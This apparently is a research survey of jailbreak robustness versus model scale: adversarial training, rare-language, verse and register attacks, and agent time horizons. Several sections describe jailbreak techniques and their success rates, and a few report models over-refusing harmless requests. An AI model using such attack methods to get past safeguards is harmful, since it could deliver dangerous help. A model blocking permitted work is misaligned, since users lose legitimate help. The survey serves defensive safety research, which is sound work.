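Attacking a larger model always takes more total computation, because each try requires running the model. To separate this effect from real resistance, Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the amount originally used to train the model. By this measure, larger models were still harder to attack for most combinations of task and attack.

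### Adversarial training

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and then train it to respond correctly to the attacks. Howe and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Attack the current model and add 200 of the attacked examples to a pool.
2. Train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.
3. Attack the updated model and start again.

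Five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. They still needed more computation, because each round takes more. If a model ten times larger needs half as many rounds, for instance, its training still requires five times as much computation. Larger models may have needed fewer examples partly because they were already more resistant before the training. Where they started with an advantage, they kept it, but the training did not widen it.

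Real attackers won't limit themselves to the attacks a developer trained against. Models trained against the strongest attack also resisted a weaker one, whatever their size. Howe and colleagues then moved the added text from the end of the input to slightly earlier. The larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the text came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, though the researchers ran that test only once per model because it took so much compute.

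Larger models withstood attacks slightly less similar to those they had trained on, but models of every size failed on attacks that were less similar still. This resembles failures moving to rarer inputs, except that the failures moved to attacks less like the training attacks, which aren't necessarily rarer.

### The offense-defense balance

Howe and colleagues asked whether attackers or defenders gain when both use more computation. They plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after adversarial training against the computation used for that training, with logarithmic axes and a separate line for each model size.

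A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles their compute, the attacker must double theirs to succeed as often. All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only ten times as much. If both sides use 100 times as much, the attack success rate goes up.

Yet Howe and colleagues think large models might eventually favor the defender, because the lines for larger models lie higher. Suppose that a small model's attacker needs 1 unit of computation when the defender has used 1 unit, and 10 units when the defender has used 100. For a larger model, the attacker needs 20 and 200 units. Each line has a slope of 0.5, so on both models the attacker's computation can grow more slowly than the defender's. But a defender who moves from the small model with 1 unit to the larger model with 100 units uses 100 times as much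 computation and forces the attacker to use 200 times as much. If each larger model shifts the line up far enough, the defender can keep this advantage by continuing to scale up.

That forecast depends on a trend continuing well beyond the sizes tested. The plot also leaves out the compute used for the larger model's original training. Part of the upward shift occurs because each try takes more compute on a larger model. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

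The two axes also differ in scope, since the defender's covers all of adversarial training and the attacker's covers an attack on a single input. One training run protects against many attackers, but many people can also use one jailbreak if it works on other requests and someone shares it.

Howe and colleagues mostly tested classifiers, such as spam filters, which have far fewer ways to fail than a chatbot. The only defense they tested was adversarial training, which companies combine with other measures.

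### Small chatbots

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 chat models with up to 5 billion parameters. The tests used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking directly. More than a third of the models complied with direct requests over half the time.

Model size had almost no correlation with average attack success (+0.11). This average hides opposite trends, which are easiest to see in the Qwen3 family. The last column shows an attack that combines an elaborate prompt with an automated search:

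| Qwen3 model | Average of all methods | Direct request | Elaborate prompt with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 45.2% | 35.7% | 41.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 50.4% | 24.3% | 60.0% |
| 4 billion | 40.5% | 22.9% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion | 40.6% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

The larger models refused direct requests more often, but this attack succeeded on them far more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rate to the larger models' greater ability to follow complicated instructions. Elaborate attacks often failed on the smallest models because the models lost track of the request and produced something irrelevant. In one model family, a method that spreads the request over several turns worked less than 10% of the time, although direct requests worked more than half the time.

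These failures fit the idea of a new tail, since a weaker model was safe only because it could not process the input. The trend doesn't hold for every attack, though. Among small models, another method generally worked better on the larger ones, but it succeeded only 10% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. A successful attack on a tiny model may also do little harm, as many of the harmful answers repeated the same vague phrases.

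Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on more text were harder to break with direct requests (a correlation of −0.49 between amount of training text and attack success) and with one simple automated attack (−0.52). For two more advanced attacks, the correlations were weak (+0.14 and +0.15) and showed no sign of a benefit. These correlations don't isolate the effect of text, because the models came from 15 families with different safety training.

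Two versions of MiniCPM in the study come close to isolating the effect of training method. Both have 2 billion parameters, but one had an additional stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Direct requests worked 18.6% of the time without this stage and 45.7% with it, and the average success rate over all attack methods rose from 41.7% to 60.5%. Training of this kind can evidently weaken refusals if it isn't aimed at safety, even when the parameter count stays the same.

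### What seven models can show

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on 250 prompts each, from five broad classes of attack. Attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

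Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict resistance to attack, but seven models are too few to support that. With seven, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The observed correlation of −0.64 falls short, though it would have been significant with eleven models. By a standard approximation, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from −0.94 to +0.22.

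Even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of size, because the models came from five developers. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and 29% of the time against Qwen2.5's model of the same size. That gap is larger than the one between the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (31%) and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 (20%).

The success rates are uncertain. Niloy and Rahaman counted a response as harmful even if it gave only partial help, and the overall rate drops from 29.1% to 2.6% without those responses. They graded the responses with Phi-4, one of the seven models they tested, and have not yet validated its grades against human ones. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. A cruder method, which looked for standard refusal phrases, more than doubled the apparent success rate against Llama 3.1, partly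 because it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

### Expert time to find a jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, for a deployed system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the earlier system, and more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the later one.

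AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The second of the two systems took about 40 times as much work to break as the first, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. Success rates alone would therefore show no progress between the systems.

The increase does not seem to come from greater capability. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. GPQA scores explained about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. Capability is only a rough stand-in for parameter count, which most of these companies don't publish.

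The same model can also be hard to jailbreak on one subject and easy on another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies said a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The gap exists because companies have built stronger defenses against biological misuse. Model size can't explain it, since both times are for the same model.

The estimated cost of finding a jailbreak varies similarly between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four frontier models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6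 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These figures are for a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's tools. Expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A determined attacker can also choose whichever capable model is easiest to break, so better defenses at one company do not stop attackers from using a less protected model elsewhere.

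### Size, safety training and classifiers

A deployed chatbot usually has several defenses. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers for harmful content. To measure how model size affects jailbreak success rates, we need to compare models of different sizes with the same defenses.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their added safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. An attacker using Fable 5 has to get past the classifiers to reach the stronger model's hacking skills, and none of that protection comes from model size.

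OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results with the production classifiers switched off, so they reflect the models themselves. Astra is the most capable of the GPT-6 models, Sol is a cheaper alternative, and Luna is the cheapest. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in a fixed set of jailbreaks:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
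|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The cheapest GPT-6 model refused jailbreak prompts far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Tests built from items that models fail have the same selection problem.

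Even so, training probably accounts for much of the gain. GPT-6 Sol was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tests, but it refused 80% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's refusals, whereas for GPT-5.6 it had mainly strengthened the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

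Comparing the three GPT-6 models avoids some of the selection problem. Astra refused most often in every category tested. An attacker drawing prompts at random from the high-risk biology set would need about four tries on average to get an unsafe answer from Luna, seven from GPT-6 Sol and 37 from Astra. OpenAI says it used the same types of data and training for all three, so a larger model may well get more out of safety training, as Howe and colleagues' results with chat models also suggest.

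But OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes or say whether each received the same amount of safety training. Luna also scored higher than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may come from refusing too much in general.

These defenses also block some harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside group, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Anthropic says it has found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that the model's classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses.

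OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that change their approach after each answer, because the fixed set of prompts can't be used to measure how well it resists a search for new jailbreaks. OpenAI counted the defense as successful only if the model gave no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks in the full system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

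OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and the company says it has since added defenses against them. One part of the testing used about 200,000 hours of processor time just to run the model under attack. The searches also had access to Astra's private reasoning and to internal safety policies, which outside attackers would not have.

Independent tests in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The tests used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. Fixed methods of disguising a request rarely worked on either model, and most successful attacks came from searches that adjusted to the model's replies.

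## Unusual phrasing and rare languages in harmful requests

Attackers can jailbreak a model without automated search by putting a harmful request into an uncommon form, such as a rare language, an encoding or a poem. These attacks are the most likely place to find a new tail of failures, because a model has to understand such a request before it can comply.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, explained how this could happen and called it mismatched generalization. Their argument has five steps:

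1. A model learns from a huge and varied collection of text, so it picks up abilities that nobody set out to teach it, such as reading encoded text.
2. Training in following instructions carries over to these abilities. A model that has learned to answer plain questions will also answer encoded ones.
3. Safety training uses fewer and less varied examples, so it carries over less far.
4. The model therefore understands and follows some harmful requests that it has never learned to refuse.
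5. Larger models have more abilities, so there will be more such requests unless developers broaden the safety training too.

The third step is the hardest to check, because companies don't publish their safety training data. Wei and colleagues tested the argument indirectly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 32 harmful requests in a common text encoding:

| Model | Harmful answer | Refused | Unclear |
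|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |

When the requests were written in plain English, each model complied with 3% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe against the encoded requests mainly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them and complied with a third, as we would expect if failures move to rarer inputs. But it refused the rest, so much of its safety training did carry over.

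Other attacks became less effective. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of role-play attacks mostly to a conflict between training a model to be helpful and training it to be safe, which doesn't depend on rare inputs. The two models also differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

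The argument would be wrong if refusals carried over to unfamiliar phrasings and languages as well as comprehension does. Larger models would then understand more of these requests but refuse them about as often as ordinary ones. To test this, researchers have to measure both comprehension and harm, ideally in models of different sizes with the same safety training.

### Harmless answers from models that don't understand

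The share of harmful answers depends on how many requests a model understands and how many of those it refuses:

harmful share = share understood × (1 − share of those refused)

Here are three invented models that receive the same requests in a rare language:

| Model | Understands | Refuses, of those understood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Middling | 70% | 50% | 35% |
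| Strong | 98% | 95% | 5% |

The weak and strong models would look about equally safe on a test that counts only harmful answers. Harm peaks at middling competence here because refusals improve later than comprehension. If refusals never caught up, harm would keep rising. If the middling model already refused 95% of what it understood, only 3.5% of its answers would be harmful and there would be no peak.

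### Seven African languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages such as Zulu could get GPT-4 to comply. Shen and colleagues later found that GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in such languages, as summarized in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025).

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested newer models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. They used three main sets of harmful requests:

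- 100 requests from an existing English benchmark, translated directly
- the same 100 requests, moved to African settings and then translated
- 343 new requests, which people in Nigeria wrote in English and native speakers then translated and adapted

A judge model labeled each answer as harmful, refused or deflected, meaning that the answer missed the point without refusing. The table shows some of the 16 models. The figures for African languages are averages over six languages, excluding isiXhosa.

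| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
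| Average of all 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, models refused 78% of the requests in English and 63% in the African languages. Most of the difference was due to more deflected answers, and harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points.

The directly translated requests best show the effect of language, because only the language changed. For the nine models with detailed results, harmful answers averaged 6% in English, 9% in Swahili and 22% in Yoruba. The differences between models were larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of these requests in English and 58% in Yoruba, while the newer and more expensive Opus 4.8 rose from 2% to 7%.

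Across OpenAI's releases, harmful answers in the African languages fell from 38.1% to 9.3%, so failures shrank on this fixed set of requests. One result for xAI's Grok models looks more like new failures appearing on rare inputs. On the locally written requests in Amharic, deflected answers fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. But refusals also rose by about 17 points, so most of the improvement in comprehension seems to have led to refusals.

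Unfamiliar settings mattered about as much as unfamiliar languages. When Akinode and colleagues moved the benchmark requests to African settings but kept them in English, the share of harmful answers from the nine models rose from 6% to 17%. The adapted requests contain more names and local detail, so they are not exact equivalents. Developers may also have trained on the original benchmark, which is public and widely used.

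The locally written set has a selection problem like the one described earlier. The researchers dropped requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which probably makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it would on an unfiltered set.

A high refusal rate can also come from general caution. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in English and 68% in Swahili.

### Does harm peak at middling competence?

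The judge model was not very reliable in these languages. Native speakers labelled 1,500 answers from five models, and the judge agreed with their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The human labels are therefore a better basis for comparing languages:

| Language | Deflected | Harmful | Refused | Harmful, excluding deflected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 63% | 22% | 15% | 59% |
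| Igbo | 51% | 22% | 27% | 45% |
| Yoruba | 39% | 34% | 27% | 56% |
| Chichewa | 22% | 42% | 36% | 53% |
| Hausa | 10% | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| Swahili | 9% | 29% | 62% | 32% |

Harmful answers were most common in Hausa and least common in Amharic and Igbo, the two languages with the most deflected answers. Models seldom missed the point in Hausa or Swahili, but they refused more often in Swahili, so harm was lower there. The last column, calculated from the other figures, leaves out the deflected answers. Among the remaining answers, refusals were not much more common in Amharic or Igbo than in Hausa, so harm was lower in those two languages largely because models so often missed the point.

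This is consistent with failures peaking at middling competence. But the table covers only six languages, different people labelled each one, and a deflected answer is only a rough sign that a model didn't understand.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured comprehension directly by asking ten models for English summaries of harmful requests. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi and four languages with less text online (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole). Models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters understood 99% of the English requests, but only 10% to 48% of the requests in the four rarer languages. The larger open models and the closed models understood 60% to 95% of the requests in those four languages.

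In the main experiment, each request came with the address of a web page that would help with it. The model could open the page or decline to. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers after opening it:

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four rarer languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Open, 27–31 billion | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
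| Closed | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

In the rarer languages, the harm rate fell for the small models and rose for the larger ones. Refusals stayed at about 25% of the small models' answers, while unusable answers rose from 8% to 22%. On requests the small models understood, their harm rate hardly changed (68% in English and 71% in the rarer languages, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text).

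The closed models gave harmful answers to 18% of all requests in English, 28% in Hindi and 55% in Igbo. Their rates in the table seem to peak in Chinese and Hindi, but the table leaves out requests for which a model never opened the page. Closed models opened it for 39% of requests in English and 71% in the rarer languages. They apparently understood even the rarer languages well enough to give harmful answers often.

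So poor comprehension protects weak models, as the new-tail reading requires. The evidence for a peak is weaker, because the groups of models differ in safety training as well as size, and Nawal and colleagues say their comparison can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would teach one model a language in stages while leaving its safety training unchanged.

### Verse and other rare registers

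In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. Across 25 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tried five other registers, including bureaucratic and theological language, on 31 newer models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 4% to 55%.

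Bisconti and colleagues say that smaller models resisted verse better than larger ones from the same developer. Their own results are mixed, as are those for the other registers:

| Models, from smaller or cheaper to larger | Unsafe answers, verse | Unsafe answers, five other registers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, mini, full | 1.5%, 3.7%, 6.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 mini, full | not tested | 22.5%, 30.2% |
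| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6%, 9.7% | not tested as a pair |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | not tested | 9.2%, 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 64.8%, 65.8%, 66.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | not tested | 77.5%, 73.2% |
| gpt-oss 20B, 120B | 23.3%, 8.9% | 59.5%, 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 49.6%, 43.4% | 61.5%, 63.6% |

The GPT-5 family fits the new-tail reading best. Verse raised the smallest model's rate of unsafe responses by less than 1 percentage point and the full model's by 5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse when an input looks strange. They tested neither explanation. Because they labeled responses only "safe" or "unsafe", a model that misread the poem counted as safe.

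Only gpt-oss and Llama 4 have public parameter counts, and in both families the larger model responded more safely to harmful requests written in verse. The developer mattered far more than size. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to requests in verse 5% of the time, and DeepSeek's did so 72% of the time.

Unusual phrasing can also make very small models comply with harmful requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers 20 styles of rewording such requests. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the style where it did worst. Choosing the worst of 20 styles exaggerates the typical effect, but this model clearly understood at least one unusual style without having learned to refuse in it. Understanding some rare forms evidently takes little capability, so not all such failures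 require a larger model.

The 55% figure for the five registers may be too high because Galisai and colleagues told their judge models to label an answer unsafe when in doubt. The rewritten requests also ask the model to interpret or translate a text, so the results don't isolate the effect of style.

These experiments used single requests, not long documents or conversations. Galisai and colleagues suggest that cluttered, intricate requests weaken refusals because post-training includes too few long examples, but they didn't test this.

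### Training against known styles

Once developers know about a style, they can train a model to refuse harmful requests written in it. Anthropic seems to have done this with role play by 2023. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play request that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless one, so it may have learned to avoid this kind of role play instead of recognizing the harm. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack still worked.

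Each known gap can close this way, but new ones will keep appearing unless the training carries over to styles the model hasn't seen. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns it contains, and supports this by combining attacks that a model can resist separately. Twenty styles make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so developers can't realistically train against every combination.

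Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted some styles much better than others. It gave unsafe answers to only 0.6% of the requests in verse but 25.5% of those in the five other registers. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) found that it also failed on about a third of harmful requests hidden in stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of requests across the five registers, which suggests that broader resistance is possible. But Anthropic doesn't say which styles it trained on, so Sonnet may have been trained on similar requests.

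Refusals carry over better between languages in at least some recent models. Opus 4.8 refused 80.7% of TukaBench's harmful requests in English and 79.9% in the African languages, while GPT-5.2 refused 90.7% and 83.1%, respectively. Here, too, the developers may have included some of these languages in safety training.

A direct test would be to train a model to refuse requests in some styles and then try it on others, but none of these studies did that. The closest controlled evidence is Howe and colleagues' work on classifiers, in which adversarial training helped against similar attacks but not against very different ones.

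For many languages, developers don't yet have what they need to build a safety test. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorted African languages into four levels of readiness for such tests, based on available text, benchmark results, national AI policies and numbers of speakers. Only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages were candidates for the top three levels. The report placed the rest directly in the lowest level, "foundational support needed".

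TukaBench covers seven languages, each with more than ten million speakers, and Akinode and colleagues left out languages with extremely little text. Current models may understand many of the excluded languages too poorly to give much harmful help in them. As models learn these languages, that protection will weaken unless they also get better at refusing harmful requests.

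## Long agent tasks that earlier models could not attempt

People wouldn't give a week-long project to a model that loses track of a job after ten minutes, so such a model has little chance to damage one. People now give long jobs to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code and editing files. An agent can fail at such a job even if it gets almost every step right.

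### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent makes an error on each step with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

success = (1 − ε)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
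| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On tasks of 100 steps, the failure rate falls from 63% to 10% and then to 1% as the agent improves. But if users give the agent tasks ten times as long after each tenfold improvement, the failure rate on their tasks stays at 63%. A test with a fixed set of tasks would still show failures shrinking.

Real agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent repairs nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step does no more harm than a rate of 0.1% with no repairs. Errors are also not fully independent, since an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong.

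### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. This is much like the tail boundary, with length in place of rarity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for some tasks.
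2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The figures for OpenAI's earlier o3 were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

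METR updated its estimates again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Faisal doesn't give the success rate behind the one-week figure.

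The longest horizons are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the task set behind that estimate, and had estimated the other times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the growth rate is better established than the length of the horizons.

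The trend follows models by release date, so it reflects better training as well as larger size.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's curves. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task:

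success = 0.5^(t/H)

This is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. Solving it for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = H × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes.

METR's own 80% estimate for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, well below 44. Ord originally considered the model a good fit to METR's data, but he gave it up in February 2026. He explains why in Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as:

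success = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When k is 1, the chance of failing per minute is constant. When k is below 1, the chance falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply:

| | Constant chance (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
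| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 0.0145 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| Success on tasks ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 21 minutes, fairly close to METR's figure, and its 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. The 7-second estimate is too uncertain to take literally. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

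The chance of failure per hour can fall even if agents do not become more careful as they work, because the harder tasks tend to fail early. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 5% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of all tasks fail. By the tenth hour, nearly all the remaining tasks are of the easier kind, so only about 5% of them fail per hour.

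METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do vary this much. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each minute carried the same independent risk of failure, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another departure from the simple model. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

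Ord also points out that k hardly changed as models improved. Better models' success rates declined in the same gradual way, but over longer tasks, as the moving-boundary reading predicts. These models also failed less often on tasks of any given length. If an agent's 50% horizon grows tenfold and k stays at 0.6, its failure rate on tasks as long as the old horizon falls from 50% to 16%.

### Shorter horizons on everyday work

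METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most have answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on the messier tasks that people give them at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work inside the company. Agents there completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs models.

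Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. He put the 80% time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its chance of failure per minute were constant, its 80% horizon across all tasks would be about a quarter of its 80% horizon on the possible ones.

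The problem also appears in data from outside AI companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The same task, five times

A success rate of 80% can mean that an agent always completes the same 80% of tasks, or that it has an 80% chance of completing each one. In the second case, if attempts are independent, five tries at the same task will almost always include at least one success, but all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Someone who needs the task done every day would find that agent much less useful than its success rate suggests.

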